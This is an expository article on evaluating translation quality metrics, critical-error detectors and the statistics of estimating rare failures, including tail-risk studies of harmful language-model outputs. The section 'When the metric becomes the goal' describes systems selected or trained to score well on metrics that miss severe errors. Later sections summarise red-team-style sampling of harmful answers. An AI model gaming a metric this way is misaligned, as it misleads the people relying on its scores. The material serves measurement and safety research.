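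Papers about the 2026 entries describe methods but do not yet report official results. *Pterodactyl* (Garland and Berger, 2026), posted in November, still describes the outcome as open. Garland and Berger also had to guess how the new side-by-side human ratings would differ from older ones, so they chose a metric whose yes-or-no decisions change little if the cut-off is slightly wrong.

### When the metric becomes the goal

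Developers also use metrics to choose among candidate translations and as a reward in training. A metric that agrees well with human ratings of ordinary translations may still disagree with human ratings of translations that a program has selected, or learned to produce, for their high scores on that metric.

When a metric doesn't penalize an error, choosing translations by their scores makes the error more common if it tends to occur alongside something that raises the score. If wrong numbers instead occur at random in one candidate in 100, and don't affect the score, about one in 100 of the chosen translations will have a wrong number too.

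Suppose a system can translate each sentence literally or freely. The free version reads better, which earns it 2 more points, but it reverses the meaning in 10 of 1,000 sentences, compared with 1 in 1,000 for the literal version. Selecting translations by a metric that can't detect reversals will favor the free version every time and produce ten times as many of them. Average human ratings might not reveal the problem either. If raters deduct 80 points for each reversal, the nine additional ones lower the free version's mean by 0.72 points, and it still comes out 1.28 points ahead.

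The effect is worse when a metric scores an error above its correction, as in the "six metres" example, because selection then directly favours the error. This problem occurs in practice, as Amrhein and Sennrich found when choosing translations by COMET led to more wrong numbers.

The WMT results also contain indirect evidence. Lavie and colleagues repeated their 2025 test without the translation systems whose developers had probably tuned them to metrics. COMET's soft pairwise accuracy rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while chrF and GPT-4.1, which are less likely targets for tuning, changed by less than 0.01. COMET was therefore less reliable for the systems that had probably been tuned to metrics like it. The program that reads only the translation improved most, by 0.112. Perhaps tuned systems learn to write text that any network trained on similar ratings will score highly. The remaining systems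 were mostly large language models and public translation services, which may differ from the excluded systems in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tuning.

*Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), which WMT's organisers released before the human ratings came in, warns that its automatic scores may favour systems that use metrics to choose their output. Lavie and colleagues advise developers not to evaluate a system with any metric used in training it. This is good advice, but a different metric only helps if it has different weaknesses. If both metrics ignore wrong digits, neither will penalise a system that has started getting more digits wrong.

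### The case for the usual tests

Thompson and colleagues start from the view that the main use of a metric is to choose between two systems. The usual tests are sensible for that purpose, but they were not designed to check whether a metric detects severe errors. A metric that gave all systems the same score would get a soft pairwise accuracy of at least 0.5, and the best metrics in 2025 reached about 0.85. A developer with twenty versions of a system and no money for human raters is much better off with one of those top metrics than with none.

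Giving most of the weight to critical errors would also make the results unreliable, because those errors are rare. In the example with six systems, metrics would be ranked mainly by how they scored 22 translations out of 6,000, and chance differences on one or two of them could change the winner. It makes more sense to test metrics on severe errors separately, using challenge sets built to contain many of them. WMT collects such sets every year, but performance on them does not count towards the official results of the 2026 score-prediction task, so a team that wants to win has little incentive to improve on them.

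The defence applies only to the use the tests were built for. A hospital that wants to know whether a particular leaflet is safe to hand out learns little from a metric's success at ranking twenty systems. Agrawal and colleagues make a similar point about medical and legal translation, where people often need to know whether a text is correct rather than how good it is.

Gao and colleagues suggest a more modest role for metrics, in which they reduce the number of human ratings but do not replace them. People rate some of the segments, the metric scores all of them, and the difference between two systems is estimated as follows:

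estimated difference = λ × (average metric difference on the unrated segments) + average of (human difference − λ × metric difference) on the rated segments

The number λ sets how much the estimate relies on the metric. The second part corrects for the metric's mistakes, so the estimate is right on average even if the metric is biased. When there are many more unrated segments than rated ones, using the metric reduces the number of human ratings needed by a fraction of about *r*², where *r* is the correlation between the human and metric differences. A correlation of 0.63 would save about 40% of the ratings.

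This makes comparisons of average quality cheaper and more trustworthy. But if the metric does not detect critical errors, only the segments that people rated can correct for them. If a system reverses a warning once in 1,000 segments and people rate 400 of its translated segments, there is a 67% chance that they will see no reversed warnings.

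## Detecting critical errors sentence by sentence

A program can also label each translation as containing a critical error or not. These labels aren't averaged, so a flag on one bad translation stays visible even if the other 999 are good. WMT first ran a competition for such programs in 2021. The best programs do fairly well on test sets in which errors are common, but on ordinary text, where errors are rare, most of their flags would be false alarms.

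### The 2021 competition

Specia and colleagues collected about 10,000 English comments by Wikipedia users, and a multilingual model translated them into German, Czech, Chinese and Japanese. Three professional translators annotated each sentence, and it was labelled as having a critical error if at least two of them marked one, even if they marked different words. The organisers removed translations with too many errors to annotate, so the data do not include the worst output. For each language, teams could train on roughly 7,000 to 8,000 labelled sentences and then had to label 1,000 new ones.

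Critical errors were far more common in these comments than in ordinary news, where the SALTED rules flagged only 0.1% to 0.2% of translations. Those rules miss many errors, but probably not enough to explain the difference.

The organisers ranked the entries by the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 if every label is right and around 0 if the labels are no better than chance:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP) × (TP + FN) × (TN + FP) × (TN + FN))

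TP is the number of errors the program flagged, FN the number it missed, FP the number of false alarms, and TN the number of harmless sentences it did not flag. A program that flags nothing would classify about 91% of the Japanese sentences correctly, but its MCC counts as 0.

| | German | Czech | Chinese | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training sentences with a critical error | 28% | 17% | 16% | 9% |
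| MCC of the organisers' baseline | 0.397 | 0.388 | 0.187 | 0.214 |
| Best MCC | 0.546 | 0.511 | 0.353 | 0.318 |
| Same entry, higher F1 score | 0.877 | 0.913 | 0.889 | 0.937 |
| Same entry, lower F1 score | 0.667 | 0.595 | 0.462 | 0.378 |

A team from Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology had the best results for German and Czech. It trained a language model to predict six measures of translation quality on 70 million sentence pairs before training it on the labelled comments. A Huawei team did best for Chinese and Japanese. It also gave its classifier translations of each comment from Google and Baidu, so that differences between the translations could reveal an error. A third team used existing tools to look for toxic language, names and sentiment, and passed the results to its classifier.

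### What the F1 scores of 0.9 describe

Specia and colleagues also write that the programs detected errors with an F1 score of around 0.9 or higher. Such a score would mean that the programs found nearly all the errors and raised few false alarms, which is hard to reconcile with an MCC of 0.318.

The appendix to their report lists two F1 scores for each entry, one for sentences with critical errors and one for sentences without. The headings must have been swapped, so the higher score, always listed under sentences with errors, is really the score for sentences without them. The Japanese test set had 1,000 sentences, of which about 90 had errors if the share was the same as in training. If 0.937 were the winning program's F1 score for sentences with errors, the program could have made at most 12 mistakes in the whole test. Its F1 score for the other 910 sentences would then have been above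 0.99, but the appendix lists 0.378.

The numbers are consistent once the headings are swapped. The published scores imply that the Japanese winner found about 35 of the 90 errors and raised about 60 false alarms, which gives an MCC of 0.32. The German winner found about 180 of 280 errors and raised about 80 false alarms.

The scores near 0.9 therefore measure how well the programs recognised harmless sentences, which is easy when most sentences are harmless. A program that flagged nothing would score 0.95 on the harmless Japanese sentences, slightly higher than the winner. The F1 score for the rare class is a better measure of whether a detector finds severe errors, and separate recall and precision scores are better still.

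MCC is more informative here, but it also depends on how common the errors are. The German winner found 64% of the errors and wrongly flagged 11% of the harmless sentences. If it kept those rates on data in which only 9% of sentences had errors, its MCC would fall from 0.546 to about 0.42. The smaller share of errors in the Japanese data could therefore explain more than half of the gap between the German and Japanese results.

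### Artificial errors in 2022

For the next competition, WMT's organisers created the errors themselves. They used a program called SMAUG to alter some existing translations of news commentary by adding or deleting text, swapping names, changing numbers or reversing the meaning (Zerva, Blain and colleagues, 2022, *Findings of the WMT 2022 Shared Task on Quality Estimation*). SMAUG could reverse meanings only in English, so the English-to-German data had no errors of that kind. People then checked the altered translations in the test set.

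This produced far more training data, about 156,000 sentence pairs for English to German and 40,000 for Portuguese to English. But the organisers worried that programs would learn to recognise the errors SMAUG generated instead of critical errors in general. They therefore ranked programs trained on the artificial errors separately from those trained only on ordinary quality ratings.

The organisers put the share of errors in the data at about 5%. The published results imply a higher share in the test sets, with 63 errors in 500 translations for English to German and 71 in 500 for Portuguese to English. The table shows how many of these each program found, with the MCC in brackets:

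| Program | Trained on artificial errors | English to German | Portuguese to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, a fine-tuned language model | yes | 55 of 63 (0.855) | 67 of 71 (0.934) |
| Best entry | yes | 61 of 63 (0.964) | 70 of 71 (0.984) |
| Baseline, a quality-estimation version of COMET | no | 12 of 63 (0.074) | 10 of 71 (−0.001) |
| CometKiwi | no | 39 of 63 (0.564) | 54 of 71 (0.721) |

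The baseline trained with artificial errors was nearly perfect, while the one trained without them did about as badly as random flagging, which would find 10 of the 71 Portuguese-to-English errors on average. Zerva and colleagues attribute the difference to patterns in the artificial errors, which a model can learn from enough examples. WMT had warned participants about this because the same two baselines had already scored about 0.9 and 0.1 on the development data.

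Even someone who knows no Portuguese can see some of the patterns. In one of WMT's examples, SMAUG deleted a reference to the governor of the Bank of Japan and left a stray comma that reveals the deletion: "A few observers, have suggested that China might consider tightening controls". Other examples are much harder to spot, such as a sentence about women on European corporate boards in which "European" became "US".

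This is another reason to distrust high scores on planted errors, particularly if the same program made the errors for training and testing. In 2021, when the errors were real, teams also had training data from the task, and none scored above 0.546. The 2021 labels were less consistent, though, which would also have lowered the scores.

CometKiwi's result is more encouraging, because the program had learned only from ordinary human ratings. In 2022, though, the programs only had to rank the translations, and the organisers then used the rankings to flag as many translations as there were errors in the test set. A user has to choose a cut-off without knowing the number of errors, which is often what they want to find out.

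### Language models as detectors

Later detectors can look for errors without any training on labelled critical errors. The language models in the Yandex study, which together found more severe errors than a second linguist, are an example. Their performance depends heavily on the instructions, however. Popov and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 several versions and compared its marks with those of the linguists:

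| Instructions | Severe errors found (recall) | Own severe marks confirmed (precision) |
|---|---|---|
| GEMBA-MQM, an older set with worked examples | 39.6% | 51.1% |
| Short task description | 46.3% | 58.6% |
| Full definitions of the error types | 42.2% | 55.2% |
| Full definitions with a short example of each error | 52.9% | 66.3% |

Adding examples to the definitions helped GPT-5.2 find more of the severe errors and made its severe marks more reliable. Definitions alone did worse than the short description, perhaps because a long list of categories helps little if the model can't distinguish between them.

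A test based on rankings would not have shown the advantage of the version that found the most severe errors. With that version, GPT-5.2 picked the better of two translations in 56.7% of pairs, compared with 60.7% with GEMBA-MQM.

Small models can also detect critical errors to some extent. *How Small Can You Go?* tested English-to-German detectors with fewer than two billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop. A clinic could use one to check translated letters without sending them to an outside company. After fine-tuning, Gemma 3 1B reached an MCC of 0.77 on a recent set of synthetic errors and took about 0.4 seconds per translation. A model with 1.7 billion parameters did better, while one with 0.6 billion tended to miss wrong names and numbers.

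The study also reports an F1 score of 0.98 for Gemma on sentences with errors. With an MCC of 0.77, an F1 score that high is possible only if the class it describes makes up about nine in ten of the sentences. The score is therefore weak evidence of how well the model would find rare errors, whether that class is the sentences with errors or the sentences without them.

### When only one translation in 1,000 has an error

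In the 2022 competition, CometKiwi found 76% of the Portuguese-to-English errors and wrongly flagged 4% of the correct translations. Suppose a similar detector finds 80% of severe errors and wrongly flags 5% of all other translations. A hospital network runs it on 100,000 translations, of which 100, or 0.1%, contain a severe error. The detector flags 80 of these 100, along with 4,995 of the other 99,900. Only 80 of its 5,075 flags, or about 1.6%, are correct.

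In general, if *p* is the prevalence of errors, *r* the recall and *f* the share of harmless translations that the detector wrongly flags,

precision = *r* × *p* / (*r* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*))

The detector itself is the same in every row of the following table:

| Translations with a severe error | Flags that are right (precision) | MCC |
|---|---|---|
| 28% (as in the German data of 2021) | 86% | 0.77 |
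| 9% (as in the Japanese data of 2021) | 61% | 0.67 |
| 1% | 14% | 0.32 |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 0.11 |

A developer who tested this detector on the German comments would conclude that six out of seven flags are right, but on the hospital's translations only about one in 63 is. The precision figures from the Yandex study don't apply to ordinary text either, because its segments were chosen for their difficulty.

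Improving recall barely helps because most of the detector's flags are false alarms. Even if it found all 100 errors, its precision would rise only to 2%. For half of its flags to be right, it could wrongly flag only about 0.08% of harmless translations, a sixtieth of its current rate. Most test sets are too small to measure such a low rate. In a set with 500 harmless translations, a detector with this rate would most likely raise no false alarms, but a detector with a rate several times higher might also raise none.

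### What such flags are good for

Even with a precision of 1.6%, the detector can save a great deal of work if a person checks its flags. About one in 63 flagged translations has a severe error, compared with an average of one in 1,000 across all translations. Yandex's in-house raters took about two and a half minutes per segment. At that pace, reading all the flagged translations would take about 210 hours, compared with 4,100 hours for everything.

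The hospital would still miss some errors, because the detector misses 20 of the 100 and the reviewers will miss some of the other 80. If the reviewers recognised only half of those 80, as the in-house raters did with severe errors, the hospital would catch 40. They might do better because they know what to look for, or worse because a person who has just read 60 harmless translations in a row is likely to pay less attention to the next one.

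The flags also help developers choose which translations to study. A random sample of 400 translations would most likely contain no severe errors, while a random sample of 400 flagged translations would contain about six. Developers can use those six to learn what kinds of sentences go wrong, and write tests or training examples for them. The flagged sample will contain only the kinds of errors the detector can find.

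Whether a program should act on the flags without a person checking them depends on how much harm a false alarm does. Showing the original text beside a doubtful translation does little harm, but withholding 5% of all translations may do a lot, particularly in an emergency when people would have no other translation. Warnings also lose their effect if they are too common. At the volume Facebook reported in 2017, a false-alarm rate of 5% would have meant about 225 million unnecessary warnings a day.

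The number of flags is a poor estimate of the number of rare errors. In the hospital example, the detector flags about 5% of translations, but only 0.1% contain a severe error. Flag counts also can't reliably show which of two systems is safer. Suppose a second system makes 200 severe errors in 100,000 translations, twice as many as the first. The detector would flag 5,150 of its translations, compared with 5,075 for the first system. But if the second system writes in a slightly more conventional style, so the detector wrongly flags only 4.9% of its harmless translations instead of 5%, its total falls to 5,050, below the first system's.

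In theory, one can correct for the false alarms:

estimated prevalence = (share of translations flagged − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

With the right values, this gives 0.1% for the first system. But if the developers believe *f* is 4.9% when it is really 5%, they get 0.23%, more than double the true figure. If they believe it is 5.1%, the estimate is below zero. The correction works well for common errors, but for rare ones the developers would need to know the false-alarm rate more precisely than they plausibly could.

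### Strict rules and sensitive detectors

The SALTED rules have the opposite strengths. Their five false alarms in 250,000 sentences amount to a rate of only 0.002%, but their recall is low. For comparison, assume that a set of strict rules finds only 10 of the hospital's 100 severe errors:

| Per 100,000 translations with 100 severe errors | Strict rules | Sensitive learned detector |
|---|---|---|
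| Severe errors found | 10 | 80 |
| Severe errors missed | 90 | 20 |
| False alarms | 2 | 4,995 |
| Flags that are right | 83% | 1.6% |

A developer can count the flags from strict rules and treat the total as the minimum number of critical errors. A company can also have a program act on each flag, for example by sending the sentence to another system to be translated again. Rules are the better choice for errors that someone can define in advance, such as a changed dose, date or unit.

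But no rule about numbers or units would have stopped "good morning" from becoming "attack them". A learned detector might catch errors that nobody foresaw, so it is the better choice when a missed error is much worse than an unnecessary check. The two are easy to use together. The rules' flags can trigger an automatic repair, and the learned detector's flags can go to a reviewer.

A second detector can also check the first one's flags. If two detectors each find 80% of errors and wrongly flag 5% of harmless translations, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will flag 64 of the 100 errors and only about 250 harmless translations. About 20% of these shared flags would be right, compared with 1.6% for one detector alone. Real detectors often make mistakes on the same sentences, especially if they were trained on similar data, so the actual gain would be smaller. Still, two rather different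 detectors may well work better than one that is slightly more accurate.

### Finding translations without errors

WMT's new task for 2026 has the opposite aim, which is to identify segments that a company could publish without a human check. A segment counts as error-free if human raters gave it at least 85 out of 100 and marked no errors in it. Errors include problems of style or register and failure to follow an instruction that came with the text. Programs may not use a reference translation.

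This approach is cautious because a person checks every doubtful segment. Suppose a program passes 40,000 of the hospital's 100,000 translations as error-free, and 5 of the 100 severe errors are among them. Readers of those 40,000 would see one severe error in 8,000 translations instead of one in 1,000. The hospital still has to check the other 60,000, so the method saves much less work than a detector that flags only 5%.

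The entries differ in how they decide whether a segment is error-free. Kim and colleagues use GPT-4.1 mini, a small language model, for all three of their passes. They merge the results and count a segment as error-free only if no error remains. This is strict, because one false alarm is enough to hold back a good segment. If each pass independently raised a false alarm in 5% of good segments, and merging removed none of them, the program would hold back about 14% of good segments.

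Garland and Berger ask GPT-5.4 for a quality score, without a list of errors, and apply a cut-off. They use ROC curves to compare versions of their instructions. A ROC curve shows, for every possible cut-off, the share of sentences with critical errors that a detector catches and the share of other sentences that it wrongly flags. Because each share is calculated within its own class, the curve doesn't change when errors become rarer. That makes it a fair way to compare detectors, but someone who sees only a good curve could easily overlook that 98% of the flags will be wrong.

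The MCC, by contrast, depends on the cut-off. In an example by Garland and Berger, two programs have similar ROC curves, but one program's MCC falls much more than the other's when the cut-off is slightly off. They prefer the more stable kind of program, which seems wise for critical errors too, since a cut-off that developers chose on one kind of text will rarely be ideal for another.

WMT's organisers presented their findings in October 2026. The programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26* lists them under the title "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators". That headline covers the evaluation tasks as a whole, and it fits the good results of small models in *How Small Can You Go?*

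A program could do extremely well on the error-free task and still miss critical errors, because MCC counts every wrongly passed segment the same. If a program wrongly passes 8,000 segments, its MCC is the same whether all of them contain only clumsy phrases or 100 of them reverse the meaning of a warning.

The labels also omit errors that the raters missed. The new side-by-side ratings may reduce these omissions, but some segments labelled "error-free" will still contain a severe error. A program that correctly holds back such a segment loses credit for it.

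Researchers cannot easily fix this with the published ratings. According to *In the Blind* (2026), WMT's 2026 data contain 561,481 marked errors, 49.1% of them major. The error-type field is empty throughout, so people would have to reread the roughly 276,000 major errors to find out how many could hurt someone.

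## How many outputs must be tested, and how rare failures are estimated

Even a perfect reviewer can find only the errors that a test happens to contain. The SALTED rules flagged about 0.12% of the sentences translated by the winner of WMT's 2021 news competition. If severe errors occur at that rate, a test of 1,000 segments contains 1.2 of them on average, and the chance that it contains none is

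(1 − 0.0012)^1000 ≈ 0.30

A developer who tests this system once therefore has a 30% chance of finding no severe errors. Comparisons between systems are just as unreliable. If a second system makes severe errors twice as often and evaluators test both on 1,000 segments, the worse system will show fewer severe errors than the better one about 18% of the time, and the same number another 18% of the time.

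At an error rate of 0.12%, an evaluator must check about 2,500 segments for a 95% chance of seeing at least one error, and many more to measure the rate. An estimated rate is typically off by about 1/√(number of errors found), as a share of the rate, so getting within about 10% requires finding around 100 errors. At 0.12%, that means checking about 83,000 segments, or 3,400 hours of reading at the pace of Yandex's in-house raters. For a rate of 1 in 100,000, *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) calculates that the same precision takes about ten million outputs.

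### What a clean test shows

Many tests of good systems find no severe errors at all. Such a result still sets an upper limit on the error rate. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of *n* outputs in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The limit is the rate at which a clean run would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who have performed a procedure on more than 30 patients without a disaster. The table applies the rule to a system that produces a million outputs a day. Its first row uses roughly the number of human ratings that each English-to-Italian system received at WMT in 2025.

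| Outputs tested without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures a day at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 430 | 0.70% | 7,000 |
| 2,000 | 0.15% | 1,500 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

A single failure does not make the test useless. With one failure the limit rises to about 4.7/*n*, and with two to about 6.3/*n*.

The limit is the highest failure rate that the test can't rule out, and treating it as an estimate of the actual rate causes problems in medicine. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug companies use the rule to state how common a side effect is when it first turns up after a drug's release. If the trials had only 300 patients, the rule gives 1 in 100, even if the side effect affects only one patient in a million. Likewise, a test of 2,000 translations that finds no severe errors can't rule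 out 1,500 severe errors a day, but it doesn't show that the system makes that many.

The calculation also assumes that raters notice every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to studying the harms of treatments, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm as well as how many patients they studied. If raters find only a share *r* of severe errors, the limit becomes 3/(*n* × *r*). WMT's annotators found 26.6% of the severe errors that a linguist had marked in the Yandex study. If raters like these found no severe errors in 2,000 outputs, the limit would be about 0.56%, or 5,600 failures a day.

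The test texts must be drawn independently from the texts that people will translate. Two thousand sentences from 20 leaflets may be closer to 20 trials than to 2,000 if the errors depend on the leaflet, for example because a drug's name triggers an error every time. Running the same 100 prompts 20 times each has a similar weakness.

### False alarms set a floor

A program can check millions of outputs, but its false alarms limit how low an error rate it can measure. When errors are very rare, the share of flagged outputs mostly reflects *f*, the share of harmless outputs that the program wrongly flags. For the hospital network's detector, misjudging *f* by 0.1 percentage points was enough to more than double the estimated error rate. Testing more of the system's outputs reduces the random variation in the share flagged, but not the uncertainty about *f*.

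To measure *f*, evaluators need outputs that they know to be harmless, and the rule of three applies again. If the detector raises no false alarms on *m* harmless outputs, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3/*m*. *The First Positive* gives the example of a medical condition so rare (one person in 250,000) that one false alarm in 13,000 tests would make about 95% of positive results wrong. Testing 13,000 healthy people without a false alarm would not rule out that rate, because the upper limit would still be about 1 in 4,300.

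Having people check every output the detector flags removes most false alarms from the estimated error rate. The rate of confirmed errors is then a minimum for the true rate, because the detector misses some errors. But the checkers also make mistakes. If they wrongly confirm one in 50 harmless flags, a detector with many false alarms will still make a flawless system look dangerous.

### Quantiles and the worst share of outcomes

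When outputs have graded penalties, evaluators can also summarise the worst outputs. The 99% quantile is the smallest penalty that no more than 1% of outputs exceed. Conditional value at risk, a measure best known from finance, is the mean penalty of the worst 1% of outputs, or another chosen share.

The three imaginary systems below have each produced 1,000 outputs and have the same mean penalty:

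| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points lost | 900 lose 5, 100 lose 15 | 980 lose 5, 20 lose 55 | 908 lose 5, 91 lose 15, 1 loses 95 |
| Mean | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 95% quantile | 15 | 5 | 15 |
| 99% quantile | 15 | 55 | 15 |
| Mean of the worst 5% | 15 | 25 | 16.6 |
| Mean of the worst 1% | 15 | 55 | 23 |
| Mean of the worst 0.1% | 15 | 55 | 95 |

System B looks safest by the 95% quantile because its 20 terrible outputs all lie beyond it. Neither quantile distinguishes System C from System A, since a quantile doesn't depend on how bad the outputs beyond it are. Conditional value at risk does, but averaging over the worst 5% of outputs still reduces the effect of C's single disaster to 1.6 points. To avoid this, the share of outputs averaged has to be about as small as the error rate.

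Estimating the average of the worst 0.1% of outputs requires a large test, because 0.1% of 1,000 outputs is only one output. If System C's true rate is one severe error per 1,000 outputs, there is a 37% chance that the next test of 1,000 contains none, and its worst 0.1% would then average 15 points instead of 95. Basing the average on 100 outputs would require a test of 100,000. Conditional value at risk therefore describes the danger better than the mean, but it does not solve the shortage of failures to measure.

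### Testing where failures are common

Evaluators can find more failures with the same effort if they mostly test the cases that are likely to go wrong, and then correct for having chosen them. This is called importance sampling. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability of a case *x* in real use, *q*(*x*) its probability in the test, and *h*(*x*) 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. For *k* tested cases, the estimate is

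estimated failure rate = (1/*k*) × sum of *h*(*x*) × *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)

The weight of a case is *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*), its probability in real use divided by its probability in the test. If a kind of sentence is 25 times as common in the test as in real use, each failure on it counts as 1/25 of a failure.

Suppose 2% of the sentences in a hospital's letters contain a dose, and a system gets 5% of these wrong but makes no other severe errors, so its true rate of severe errors is 0.1%. A random test of 2,000 sentences would contain two errors on average. If half of the 2,000 sentences are instead chosen because they contain a dose, the test will contain about 50 errors. Each error is then weighted by the share of dose sentences in the letters divided by their share in the test, which is 0.02/0.5 = 0.04. The estimate is 50 × 0.04/2,000 = 0.1%, which matches the true rate. It is typically off by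 about 14% of its value, compared with about 70% for the random test. A random test would need about 50,000 sentences to be as precise.

The weights are needed to convert the 2.2% error rate on the SALTED sentences with swapped units into a rate for ordinary news.

This method is risky when failures also occur where the evaluator did not expect them. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage and warns that the weights can become extremely large. In the hospital example, sentences without a dose have a weight of 0.98/0.5 = 1.96, so a single error in one of them would roughly double the estimate. The estimate can also be too low. If the system also makes a severe error in one of every 1,000 sentences without a dose, the test has a 37% chance of containing none of these errors. The estimate would then be about half the true rate, and the results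 would not reveal the mistake.

Kim and colleagues limit the weights by drawing a fixed share of the test from the original distribution. If that share is 10%, no case can have a weight above 10. They also use a program to learn which inputs cause failures. It starts with a random sample, identifies which features occur in the failures, makes those features more common in the next sample, and repeats this for ten rounds.

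They tried this on school maths problems, generating about 100,000 versions of each by changing the names and numbers. The failures were very concentrated. On a problem about juggling balls, for example, 82% of the wrong answers by gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, came when one particular fraction was 2/7. In the best case, the method needed 156 times fewer answers than random testing for the same precision, but on the other problems the reduction was never much above 17-fold, and sometimes there was none. The method worked best when each model answered a question many times and only the majority answer counted, which removes occasional errors and leaves systematic ones.

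The results separated models that would look equal on an ordinary test. On one problem, three models were more than 99.9% accurate, but their failure rates ranged from 0.025% for gpt-oss-20b to 0.061% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Where a model made no mistakes in a million samples, Kim and colleagues gave an upper limit of 0.00053% for its failure rate. The limit is 5.3/*n* instead of 3/*n* because they used a higher confidence level.

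Translation tests could use the same approach for errors that a program can check. Instructions such as "Take 5 ml twice a day" have many versions, and if a system fails mainly on particular combinations of number and unit, a program could learn to test those combinations more often. Errors like translating "good morning" as "attack them" do not fit a template, so an evaluator would have to guess where to look.

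### One answer or ten thousand

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same input can produce a harmless answer on one run and a harmful one on another. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters with 313 requests for harmful help that a safe model should refuse. For each request, they first collected one answer by always taking the most likely next word, and then 10,000 randomly sampled answers. A second program judged which answers were harmful.

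| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one answer each | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

In the last column, the figure for Llama-3.1-8B means that 74.0% of the requests led to a harmful answer at least once, not that 74.0% of its answers were harmful. The figures also depend heavily on the judge. If it mislabeled one in 10,000 harmless answers as harmful, a model that always refused would appear to fail on 63% of requests. Such errors probably don't explain most of the result for Llama-3.1-8B, though, because if they were that frequent for every model, Olmo-3-7B could not have stayed at 17.9%.

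Collecting 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of computation, so the researchers used importance sampling here too. They drew answers from an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers more often, then weighted each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. These estimates matched the brute-force ones with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000. The method also worked for made-up facts and for flattery of the user, and it reduced the number of samples needed by more for the rarer of the two.

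Angell and colleagues could check only the more common failures this way. They excluded requests that produced no harmful answer in 10,000 attempts, but some of their estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion. An estimate that low is best read as "very rare under this wording". Rewording a request can also change the probability greatly. The researchers had another model paraphrase each request 25 times without trying to trick the model being tested. In one case, the paraphrase with the highest estimate raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B from about 1 in 7 million to 1 in 700. A precise estimate for one wording is therefore little evidence of how often users who ask for the same thing will get a harmful answer.

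Building a separate version of the model to sample from takes work, and a poor choice leads to under-coverage. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) avoid this step in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* by sampling only from the original model. Their program starts many answers at once and regularly pauses to shift effort to the partial answers that seem more likely to end in a failure, which it identifies from the model's internal activity. The evaluator therefore needs access to the model's internals, as with the method of Angell and colleagues.

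### Reaching a rare failure in steps

Outsiders who can only send a commercial model prompts and read its answers need a different method. One solution is to split a small probability into a product of larger ones:

*P*(severe) = *P*(level 1) × *P*(level 2, given level 1) × … × *P*(severe, given the last level)

Each level is a milder form of the failure, so an ordinary sample is large enough to estimate each factor. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, applied this to answers that run on for at least 20,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which waste computing time. They sent Claude Sonnet 4.6 a thousand prompts and kept the tenth with the longest answers, which had at least 878 tokens. They then generated variations of those prompts that also produced answers of at least 878 tokens, and again kept the longest tenth. After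 three such steps the minimum was 8,118 tokens, and 33.5% of the prompts at that level led to answers of 20,000 tokens or more. The estimate is therefore

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.000335, or about 1 in 3,000

This took 3,700 answers. The same number chosen at random would have included about one answer of that length, too few for a useful estimate.

For GPT-5.4 the estimate was 1.3%, about 39 times as high. The comparison is not fair, however, because the models ran at different levels of reasoning effort, which affects the length of their answers. The researchers also generated the prompts from random numbers, as strings of 40 tokens unlike anything a person would write, and Claude's safety filter blocked 73% of the first batch. With some open models, generating the strings differently changed the estimate by a factor of up to 100. Eshra and colleagues state that their figures are not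 failure rates in real use.

The method would be hard to apply to a translation that reverses a warning. An answer must reach 8,000 tokens before it can reach 20,000, but a translation either keeps the word "not" or omits it, so there may be no useful intermediate levels. The probability that the model assigns to the wrong word could perhaps serve as a graded score, but many commercial services do not reveal it.

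### Extrapolating from the worst cases seen

All these methods count failures, so some must occur during testing. Extreme value theory, which hydrologists use to estimate the risk of floods larger than any on record, offers a way to forecast failures that have not yet occurred. It relies on the fact that the highest values in large samples often follow a regular pattern, even when the rest of the data do not.

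Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study mostly by researchers at Anthropic, applied this to language models. For each test query they measured the probability *P* that the model responds with a particular harmful output. Even if no query in the test leads to a failure, some come closer to it than others. The aim is to forecast the tail quantile *Q*(*n*), the probability that only one query in *n* reaches or exceeds. It serves as a forecast for the riskiest of *n* queries. The researchers converted each probability into a score,

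score = −ln(−ln *P*)

and fitted a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test:

ln(1/*n*) = *a* × score + *b*

Here 1/*n* is the share of queries with at least that score. Extending the line to a larger *n* gives the forecast.

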